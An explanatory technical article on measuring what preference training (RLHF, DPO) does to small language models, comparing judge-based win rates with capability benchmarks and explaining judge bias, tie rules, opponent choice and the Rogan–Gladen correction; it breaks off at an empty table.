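# Evaluating small aligned language models with preference win rates and capability benchmarks

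## What the two kinds of test measure

A small language model is a neural network that generates text and has roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The last stage is usually preference training, in which developers collect judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then adjust the parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. A model trained this way is called aligned, which doesn't necessarily mean it is safe.

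Developers tend to publish two kinds of number. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's answer. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored by the share the model gets right. Two common benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school arithmetic word problems. The two numbers can rise together, but one can also rise without the other.

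### From base model to aligned model

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). When it gets a question, it therefore continues the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

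In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on only those examples. This teaches the model to answer a prompt rather than continue its text. The resulting SFT checkpoint is the natural baseline for measuring what preference training changed.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes over from there, in a form that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established with OpenAI's InstructGPT. People compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers train another network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts those choices. In the usual formulation equal scores mean an even chance of either answer winning, and a gap of 1 means about 73% for the higher one. The language model then writes answers to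 a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to y given x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under the SFT checkpoint. The subtracted term penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT checkpoint, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the model in training can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

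Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective, which has a known best solution. In that solution the reward of an answer equals β · log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So the developers can fit the language model directly to pairs of answers by minimising

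−log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the 8-billion-parameter version of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English model, was trained with SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from the SFT checkpoint and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, grade most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They paired the best answer with the worst if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. With a smaller set of pairs graded for safety, the total was 154,561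 pairs. The training preferences therefore came from a language model, which matters when interpreting win rates that also come from a language model.

Many developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. If a model has been through both preference training and this stage, a gain on a mathematics benchmark may have nothing to do with preference training. The only way to tell is to test a checkpoint saved between the two stages.

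### The win rate

Call the tested model π and its opponent π₀. The win rate is

W = E over x, y ~ π(·|x), y₀ ~ π₀(·|x) of [ P(judge prefers y to y₀ | x) ]

The E stands for expected value, or average, over the prompts x that the evaluator cares about and the answers each model might give, since a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt in different ways. The evaluator can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it with held-out prompts, which were not used in training or in choosing settings or checkpoints. For each prompt, they usually take one answer from each model, ask the judge which is better, and count the results. The judge may be a person, a language model or a reward model.

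A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the tested model. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a starker case. One team's model, after SFT and DPO, beat the baseline on 64% of the team's own 50 prompts and lost on 2%. The SFT-only version had beaten the baseline by the same 64% to 2%. When the two versions were compared directly, the DPO version won on six of 50 prompts and lost on five, with 30 ties and nine prompts on which both answers failed, so there is no sign that DPO added anything. Someone who saw only the DPO version's result against the baseline could have credited DPO with a gain that came from SFT.

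A win rate also needs a stated rule for ties. On those 50 prompts, the SFT+DPO model scores 12% if only outright wins count, 55% if ties are dropped, and 51% if each tie counts as half a win.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that when pairwise preferences are the only data, the win rate is the only evaluation that meets two conditions, up to a rescaling of the judge's probabilities. The evaluation must score a single answer higher when the judge is more likely to prefer it, and it must weight prompts and answers by how often they actually occur. The proof is sound, but it assumes that preferences are the only evidence. When a question has a known answer, there is more evidence, which a benchmark can use.

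### Benchmark accuracy

For a benchmark of m questions, accuracy is

A = (1/m) · Σ 1[ the model's answer to question i matches the known answer ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There is no opponent in the formula and no judge. One model gets one score, and a before-and-after comparison means running the same questions twice and subtracting. The win rate against the SFT checkpoint is already a comparison, with 50% as its mark for "no difference" when ties count half. Accuracy has a different reference point, the score from guessing, which on MMLU's four-option questions is 25%. That matters for small models, since some of them score not far above it.

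The two kinds of test also differ in breadth. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, point out that standard benchmarks have many questions on a narrow subject, while benchmarks scored by a language-model judge have few questions, because each judgment costs money, and spread them over a very wide range of subjects.

Suppose two models are given this problem: "A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 17. How many are left?" One model restates the problem, sets out numbered steps, multiplies 5 by 12 to get 60, subtracts 17 and wrongly gets 53, then puts that result in bold and adds a friendly closing line. The other model writes only the correct answer, 43.

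| Scored by | Worked answer ending in 53 | "43." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 0 | 1 |
| Judge who checks the subtraction | loses | wins |
| Judge who goes by presentation | wins | loses |

The result in the benchmark row is not open to dispute, as long as the scoring program extracts the number from the text correctly. The results in the other two rows depend on the judge, and a language model can be the kind of judge described in the last row. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, the model's score from the judge fell by only 13%.

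Win rates can capture real differences in quality that benchmarks miss. If the prompt were changed to "show my daughter how to work this out", "43." would be a poor answer, but a program that looks only for the number would still give it full marks. Much of what people want from a chat model has no answer key.

### Why evaluators came to use both

Ouyang and colleagues reported both kinds of result in 2022. Their labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But scores fell after RLHF on several public datasets, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss of capability from preference training an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original training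 text into the RLHF updates.

A year later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the explicit case for pairing the tests in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They observed that users strongly preferred aligned chat models to their base models, while scores on conventional benchmarks did not always improve to match. Their opening example is an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The base model LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it, both answered that the money supply increases. They were then asked for three ways this affects daily life, a follow-up that MMLU does not include. LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna explained interest rates, inflation and jobs.

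"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" proposes supplementing the existing benchmarks with human votes and, as a cheaper substitute for those votes, the judgments of a strong language model. Some of its results appear below. MT-Bench is the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, and in these results GPT-4 graded each answer out of 10. Each answer is graded on its own, so the scores are not win rates, but they rest on the same kind of judgment.

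| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, small selected set (4.8M tokens) | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, full set (370M tokens) | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |

Training on about 3,000 conversations doubled the GPT-4 grade but raised MMLU by only two points. Training on the full set added nearly ten more points of MMLU and almost nothing to the grade. Human votes showed a similar gap between two models with nearly the same MMLU score. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) lists MMLU scores alongside MT-Bench scores and Elo ratings from its public voting site. The full-set Vicuna-7B was rated 1008 and LLaMA-13B 826, a difference that predicts about 74% of votes for Vicuna.

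These figures give the argument only limited support. Vicuna was trained with SFT on shared conversations, so the table reflects fine-tuning in general and doesn't isolate preference training. The full-set row also shows that benchmarks can sometimes tell chat models from base models, since MMLU rose by 12 points there. The figures do support the narrower claim by Zheng and colleagues that no single benchmark was enough to determine which model was better. Newer models are still evaluated with both kinds of test. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for example, used benchmarks with known answers and a language-model judge.

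### Four possible outcomes

With the SFT checkpoint as the baseline, preference counts as having risen when the aligned model wins on more than half of the prompts, with each tie counted as half a win. Combining this result with the change in benchmark accuracy gives four possible outcomes.

- Both rise. Lambert expects something like this from preference training, which he describes as largely a matter of style with a smaller gain in capability.
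- Only one rises and the other stays where it was. The small Vicuna run is the familiar version, with the judge's grade up and MMLU nearly flat, but the reverse can happen too.
- One rises while the other falls, as with InstructGPT before the developers mixed the original training text back in.
- Neither moves. The 50-prompt comparison between SFT and SFT+DPO looks like the preference half of this. For the accuracy half, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO brought only marginal improvements over strong SFT, on a model about the size of GPT-2, smaller than most of the small models now in use.

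A win rate and a benchmark score can seem to disagree because of chance (six wins against five is weak evidence of a difference), because the scoring program misread the answers, because the model changed, or because the judge rewards something other than what the evaluator cares about. It makes sense to check these causes in that order. Testing for chance needs only the existing counts, and misread answers show up in the saved outputs, whereas checking the last two usually requires new runs or new judgments.

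## How to run the preference comparison

The evaluator chooses the prompts, the opponent and the judge, and some of these choices can change the win rate more than preference training does. It's best to make these choices before seeing any verdicts and to write them down, along with the generation settings, the order of the answers and the rule for ties.

### Prompts

Zhang and Ranganath's argument for the win rate shows why the prompts matter so much. In the simplest case, there is one prompt and each model has only one possible answer. Under their first condition, the score must then be h(P), where P is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer and h is any function that rises with P. A real evaluation, with many prompts and many possible answers, is a weighted mixture of these simple cases. Under their second condition, its score must be the same weighted mixture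 of the simple cases' scores. The score must therefore be the average of h(P) over the prompts, the tested model's answers and the opponent's answers. If h(P) is just P, this is the ordinary win rate.

Developers sometimes report other numbers in place of a win rate, but these don't measure the same thing. DPO training logs, for example, usually include the share of stored answer pairs on which training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model might almost never write either answer, so this share doesn't reflect what a user would see. Zhang and Ranganath cite evidence that such measures correlate only weakly with win rates.

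The evaluator chooses the mix of prompts, and this choice can change the result. Suppose an aligned model wins 70% of comparisons on writing prompts and 40% on maths prompts. With four writing prompts for every maths prompt, its win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. With the proportions reversed, it is 46%. An evaluator would conclude that preference training helped in the first case and hurt in the second, and each conclusion would be right for the prompts used. The mix should therefore match the model's intended use. The evaluator should also publish the win rate for each kind of prompt, so that readers with another use in mind can reweight the results.

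The prompts also have to be new to the model. If training has already pushed the model towards a preferred answer to a prompt, the win rate on that prompt partly measures memory. The preference-training data is an obvious source of such leaks, because developers often set aside part of it for testing. These datasets can hold several answer pairs for the same prompt, so a random split of the pairs puts some prompts in both the training and test sets. Splitting by prompt fixes this, but the evaluator still has to search for reworded copies of training prompts. Picking the best of ten checkpoints by win rate and then reporting that same win rate is also a leak.

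Public benchmarks don't remove the problem. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a widely used preference benchmark. The sources include the test sets of Open Assistant and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Developers train chat models on the training portions of both datasets. A model trained on either one has therefore been trained on the same kind of request that AlpacaEval uses, though not on the test prompts themselves.

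Even a clean held-out split of the preference data shows only whether the model learned the preferences in that dataset, for prompts like the ones in it. This is still useful, since a model that fails the test probably didn't learn much from the training. For example, a small model meant to answer tenants' questions for a housing office might have had preference training on general trivia and coding requests. A high win rate on held-out trivia would be weak evidence that it answers tenants well. A better test set would be a random sample of real questions from the office or, before launch, questions written by people who handle tenants' questions.

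### The opponent

If the question is whether preference training helped, the opponent should be the SFT checkpoint. More generally, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing directly with a natural opponent where there is one, such as an existing training method that a new one is meant to improve on. For up to three models, they recommend comparing every pair, which means three comparisons for a base model, an SFT checkpoint and an aligned model.

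Many published win rates instead use a fixed strong model as the opponent. Readers can then compare a new model with others that faced the same opponent, but this method works badly for small models. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an early GPT-4 as the opponent. Google's Gemma 2B scored 3.0%, Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 4.6%, and the newer Llama 3 8B scored 20.6%.

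Suppose an SFT checkpoint wins 15 of 500 comparisons (3%) with a strong opponent and the aligned model wins 20 (4%). Both checkpoints lose on at least 465 of the prompts, so those prompts can't separate them. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about six wins, so a lead of five is little evidence that the aligned model is better.

Comparing the two checkpoints directly makes it easy to detect the difference in quality that was invisible when each was compared with the strong opponent. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each model has a fixed strength and that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The checkpoints' odds of beating the strong opponent were 3 to 97 and 4 to 96, which differ by a factor of 1.35, so the aligned model should win about 57% of direct comparisons, or 287 out of 500. If the two were equally good, it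 would usually win between about 239 and 261.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is only approximate, because language-model judges sometimes have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A direct comparison could therefore contradict the indirect estimate as well as make it more precise, which is another reason to run one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the opponent on a later version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts did little to rank the other models. Rankings based on o3 as the opponent agreed least with human rankings, while those based on mid-ranked opponents agreed more.

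Small models win more than a negligible share of comparisons against a weaker opponent, but their win rates may still be too close to tell the models apart. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) tested nine versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. All nine won between 31% and 36% of the time. The version with DPO won 34.4% and the model it started from won 32.9%. The standard deviation of each figure was about 1.7 points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

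The comparison against the SFT checkpoint should be the test of whether preference training worked. If there's money for a second comparison, a fixed opponent is a reasonable choice.

### Generation settings

Both models should get the same prompts, length limit, system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) and temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). The system prompt alone can change the score. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt describing an assistant who "thoroughly explains things with as much detail as possible", and its Arena-Hard score rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus. A developer who tests an aligned model with a system prompt like that, and the SFT checkpoint without it, could mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

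A tight length limit cuts off more answers from a model that tends to write longer ones, leaving the judge with unfinished text. The evaluator should count the cut-off answers for each model and raise the limit if the counts differ much. The chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, has to match the one used in training. With the wrong template, a small model may continue past the end of its answer or write the user's next message.

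A sensible temperature is the one the deployed model will use. Reading about twenty pairs of answers before paying for any verdicts will usually reveal a broken template or a bad length limit.

### The judge

Swapping one strong judge for another can double a model's score. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the score of Yi 34B, an open model, rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. Favouritism towards the judge's own family may explain some of the 11 to 17 points that the three Claude models gained, but it can't explain the even larger gains of Yi and Starling 7B. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus gave harsh verdicts less readily and sometimes missed small errors that GPT-4 Turbo marked down. Randomness in the verdicts had little effect by comparison, as three runs of the same judge on the same model gave 23.1%, 22.9% and 22.8%.

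The choice of judge still matters with newer models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as right or wrong, under several prompts and settings. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but the kind of error varied much more. Changing the judge model moved leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points. More detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points.

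The 96.5% is probably an upper limit for preference comparisons, where judges compare open-ended answers without a correct answer to refer to. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave every judge the correct answer, and for most questions they treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth.

The evaluator should fix the judge model and version, publish the judging prompt, and avoid any judge that helped to make the training data. If the same language model graded the pairs for DPO and judges the aligned model, a high win rate may only mean that the aligned model has learned to match that grader's preferences. A second judge from a different developer is an easy safeguard. If the two judges rank the checkpoints differently, the evaluator needs human labels before drawing a conclusion.

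### Answer order and ties

Many judges favour an answer because it comes first or second. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted the pairs on which the two verdicts didn't match.

| Judge | Pairs with mismatched verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.4% |
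| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |

The lowest-ranked judges in the table are models that someone might run at home to save money. Stronger judges did better, but they too were less consistent when the answers were similar. On a harder set, in which one model had written all the answers to each question, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of cases. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of the harder pairs. An SFT checkpoint and the aligned model made from it often write similar answers, so an evaluator comparing them should expect inconsistency rates closer to those on the harder set.

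The order in which a judge sees two answers can change the win rate. Suppose that on 100 prompts a judge decides 60 on merit, 30 for each model, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40. The aligned model wins 70% if its answer always comes first and 30% if it always comes second. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging gives the correct win rate of 50%. Assigning the order at random also removes the bias on average, with half as many judgments, but leaves more noise in the result.

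Evaluators commonly combine the two verdicts either by counting a win only when both orders agree and calling everything else a tie, or by scoring each verdict as 1, ½ or 0 and taking the mean for the prompt. Either method is fine if the report states which was used, but the evaluator must not treat the two verdicts as separate prompts. Arena-Hard, for example, produces 1,000 verdicts per model from 500 prompts.

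The safest rule for ties is to count each one as half a win. The win rate is then above 50% exactly when the model has more wins than losses. Dropping ties preserves this but makes the lead look larger, especially when there are many ties. If only outright wins count, a model can score below 50% despite having more wins than losses. The SFT+DPO model, for example, had six wins and five losses on 50 prompts and scored 12%. The judge should be allowed to declare a tie, because otherwise a judge that finds no difference has to pick an answer anyway and may choose based on position or length. It also helps to record ties in which both answers were good separately from ties in which both failed, since a small model can have many of the second kind.

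### Checking the judge against people

To check whether the judge prefers the answers that people would prefer, the evaluator needs people to label some of the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. Order swapping doesn't test this. Such checks seem to be rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of studies with a language-model judge had explicitly checked it against people.

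The labels yield two numbers. Let q₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the aligned model's answer when people do, and q₀ the share on which it picks the SFT checkpoint's answer when people do. If people would prefer the aligned model with probability θ, the judge will prefer it with probability

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term covers the pairs that the judge gets right in the aligned model's favour, and the second covers those that it wrongly gives to the aligned model. Solving for θ gives

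θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model judges and supplied a confidence interval. That version was written for right-or-wrong marking, but it also works for pairwise choices with only two outcomes, so it is simplest to set ties aside first.

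Here is a worked case. On 500 prompts without ties, the judge prefers the aligned model 62% of the time. People label 200 of the pairs and prefer each model about half the time. The judge agrees with them on 85% of the pairs where they chose the aligned model, but on only 65% of those where they chose the SFT checkpoint. So

θ = (0.62 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.50 = 54%

Most of the apparent gain disappears because, with these error rates, two equally good models would produce a raw win rate of 60% (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.60).

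The corrected figure is also much less certain than the raw one, since q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. Its variance is approximately

[ p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² · q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1−q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of pairs the judge has compared, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human labels in favour of each model. With 100 labels each way, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from about 40% to 69%. Adding more prompts for the judge would shrink only the first term. Even with an unlimited number, the interval would still extend about 12 points either side.

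If the 200 human labels come from a random sample of the pairs, they alone would give an interval of about 7 points either side, so in this case the evaluator would do better to use them directly and ignore the judge. The judge is worth using only if it is accurate. If it agreed with people 95% of the time in both directions, the corrected interval would be about 6 points either side, and it would keep shrinking for a while as the judge compared more pairs.

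Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reached a similar conclusion for a related problem, certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. They combined 100 human labels with 10,000 verdicts from a judge. The combined test was more powerful than one using the human labels alone only when the judge was good enough, and it was always less powerful than a test using the judge's exact error rates.

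The labels used to estimate q₀ and q₁ should come from answers by the two models under comparison, even though borrowing the values from an earlier evaluation would save labour. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled pairs differ from the test pairs, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that when the rates differ, using one set for two models can bias the comparison between them, severely if q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. In the worked case, if q₀ were really 0.55 for this pair of models, the corrected win rate would be 42.5% instead of 54%, which would reverse the verdict.

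### When the judge has also picked the answers

A 2025 student report from a Stanford reinforcement learning course used the same reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, to judge every comparison and, in some of them, to pick one side's answers. The students put a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters through SFT, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The DPO version beat the SFT checkpoint 62% of the time. The students then had the DPO version write four answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and compared that answer with a single one from the SFT checkpoint. With the same reward model as judge, the win rate rose to as much as 93.5%.

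This kind of selection produces a high win rate even when the models are identical. For example, one copy of a model might give one answer while a second copy gives four, of which only the one the reward model scores highest is kept. If the reward model also judges the comparison, the second copy wins 80% of the time, because each of the five answers is equally likely to score highest. A judge whose preferences were unrelated to the reward model's would put the win rate at 50%.

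The DPO version already won 62% of the time with one answer per prompt. If the scores for each prompt follow bell curves of equal width, using the best of four answers should raise that to about 89%. The students reported between 87.5% and 93.5%, depending on the temperature, so picking the answers with the judge's own scores could account for nearly all of the rise.

The picked answers may still have been better. The students read the outputs and found less repetition and fewer invented facts after reranking. One of the plain DPO answers, about improving a chocolate cake, repeated "pineapple" dozens of times, which a 62% win rate doesn't reveal. Measuring the improvement would require a judge that had no part in the selection, and the SFT checkpoint would need four tries as well. The 93.5% was achieved by a small model plus a reward model 140 times its size, so anyone who deploys only the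 small model won't get it.

### AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

Three public benchmarks account for many of the preference results that developers publish.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | text-davinci-003 in version 1, GPT-4 Turbo in version 2 | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None in the usual version, which grades each answer out of 10 | GPT-4 |
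| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | Probably o3-mini | Varies |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are both still in use in 2026; Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their experiments on them. EvalScope also still supports the older Arena-Hard, and its *arena hard* page lists the original opponent and judge as the defaults, with both answer orders. The latest evidence here for MT-Bench is from 2025, when Yao and colleagues used it for their small Qwen models. The opponent in Arena-Hard v2.0 appears to be o3-mini, judging by its score of exactly 50 in Wizwand's results table, *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, which is the score a model gets against itself.

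AlpacaEval's second version also offers a win rate adjusted for the length of the answers.

Arena-Hard's prompts separate strong models well, but they are deliberately unrepresentative of what users ask. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 questions from users of the voting site Chatbot Arena into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then rated prompts on seven criteria, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues kept 250 topics that averaged at least six out of seven, and drew two prompts from each. Version 2.0 has 500 similarly demanding prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. In v0.1, the judge chooses among five labels, from a clear win to a clear loss, and a clear loss lowers the score more than a narrow one. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into an estimated win rate, so the score isn't a plain share of wins.

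The prompts are the most useful part of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard for someone testing a small model. The evaluator can use them to compare the model with its SFT checkpoint, provided that neither the prompts nor close copies were in the training data. The result won't be comparable with a published leaderboard, which is also true of any score from a different judge.

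## How to run the capability benchmarks before and after alignment

Free software such as EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness gives a model a benchmark's questions, marks its answers and reports a percentage score. The score depends on how the software asks the questions and reads the answers. These settings can change a small model's score by 50 points, so an evaluator who changes one between the runs before and after alignment can easily mistake its effect for a gain or loss from alignment.

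### Choosing the benchmarks

A benchmark can't show much of a loss if the model scored near chance before alignment. Suppose a model can answer a share k of some four-option questions and guesses the rest, so that it scores k + (1 − k)/4. If preference training then cuts k by a quarter, a model that started with k at 60% falls from 70% to 59%, while one that started at 10% falls only from 32.5% to 30.6%, which is hard to tell from noise.

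Scores near chance are the main concern when looking for an alignment tax. Scores near the ceiling are less of a problem, because a model that already scores 95% on a benchmark has little room to improve, but a loss would still be visible.

Small models often have such scores. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, describes most existing benchmarks as too hard for models of that size. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), about a compact Hindi model, warns that the multiple-choice format may be less sensitive to improvements in small models. One common remedy is the cloze format, in which the software measures how likely the model is to continue the question with each full answer, instead of asking it to choose a letter from A to D. A tiny model may well continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" even if it is very bad at picking the right letter.

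The developers of the Hindi model tried candidate benchmarks on an early version to find the ones that gave early signs of improvement. An evaluator can similarly run candidates on the SFT checkpoint and drop those on which it scores within a few points of random guessing. The evaluator has to do this before anyone sees the aligned model's scores.

For stronger small models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is a good guide to what developers now publish. Its two smallest models, E2B and E4B, have about 5 and 8 billion parameters in total. These are some of their scores, in percent:

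| Area | Benchmark | E2B | E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options) | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2026 (a school competition) | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 38.0 | 44.0 |

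IFEval gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFBench does the same with less familiar instructions. Both models already score near the maximum on IFEval, so it can reveal harm but very little improvement, whereas IFBench leaves room for scores to rise or fall. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

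Google ran all of these in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Weaker models without such a mode would score close to zero on some of them, so the older benchmarks still suit those models. *IronLLM* and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 1.9 billion parameters, both report MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions), GSM8K and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks). A reasonable set for a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters would be MMLU, GSM8K, a coding benchmark and IFEval, plus a test close to the model's intended use.

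### One protocol for every checkpoint

The evaluator should run the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the aligned model with the same software version, questions and settings. Taking the "before" score from a published report is risky because the developer may have used a different prompt.

Testing the earlier checkpoints also shows when a loss occurred. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on plain text about a collection of stories, then applied their own variant of DPO. The model's average over six benchmarks fell by 7.1 points in total, including 6.3 points before preference training began. Someone who tested only the first and last checkpoints would probably have blamed DPO for the whole loss.

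Some models go through several more stages. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an 8-billion-parameter model that went through SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, DPO and then a further alignment stage based on a written charter. They released the intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can isolate the effect of DPO by using the reinforcement learning checkpoint as the "before" model. The evaluator also has to keep the thinking mode the same in both runs, because turning it on in the chat template raises this model's mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points.

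The base model can't be tested in quite the same way, because it only continues text and usually has no chat template. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) therefore gives tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. According to Google DeepMind, Gemma 4's base and chat models end their answers with different tokens, and software set to stop at the wrong one may let the model continue past its answer. Comparisons with a base model are therefore always a bit rough. The SFT checkpoint and the aligned model normally share a template and an end token, so there is no good reason to test them differently.

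### Likelihood or generated text

The software can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. With likelihood scoring, it computes log π(a|x), the log-probability that the model assigns to each option a after the question x, and picks the option with the highest value. Some benchmarks first divide the log-probability by the length of the option, because longer text tends to have a lower probability. With generation, the model writes an answer and a program searches the text for the chosen letter.

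*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores generated answers because several commercial models don't provide log-probabilities and because likelihood scoring can introduce biases from tokenization and length correction. The paper acknowledges that scores from generated answers may depend on how well a model follows a format as well as on what it knows. This is a serious drawback in a before-and-after comparison, since preference training changes how a model phrases its answers.

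Scoring a benchmark by both likelihood and generated answers helps to separate lost knowledge from a change in how the model presents its answers. If the score on generated answers falls while the likelihood score holds steady, the model probably still knows the answers but has started to present them differently. Code and mathematics with written reasoning both require generation, so the evaluator has to read the outputs to tell which change occurred.

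When the model generates its answers, the scoring program will be unable to read some of them, and the score depends on whether those count as wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested several preference methods on four-option questions about the stories and scored only answers in the required format. The figures below are for the model before preference training and after training with IPO, a variant of DPO. The last column is the product of the other two and is approximate.

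| Model | Readable answers | Correct, of readable | Correct, of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
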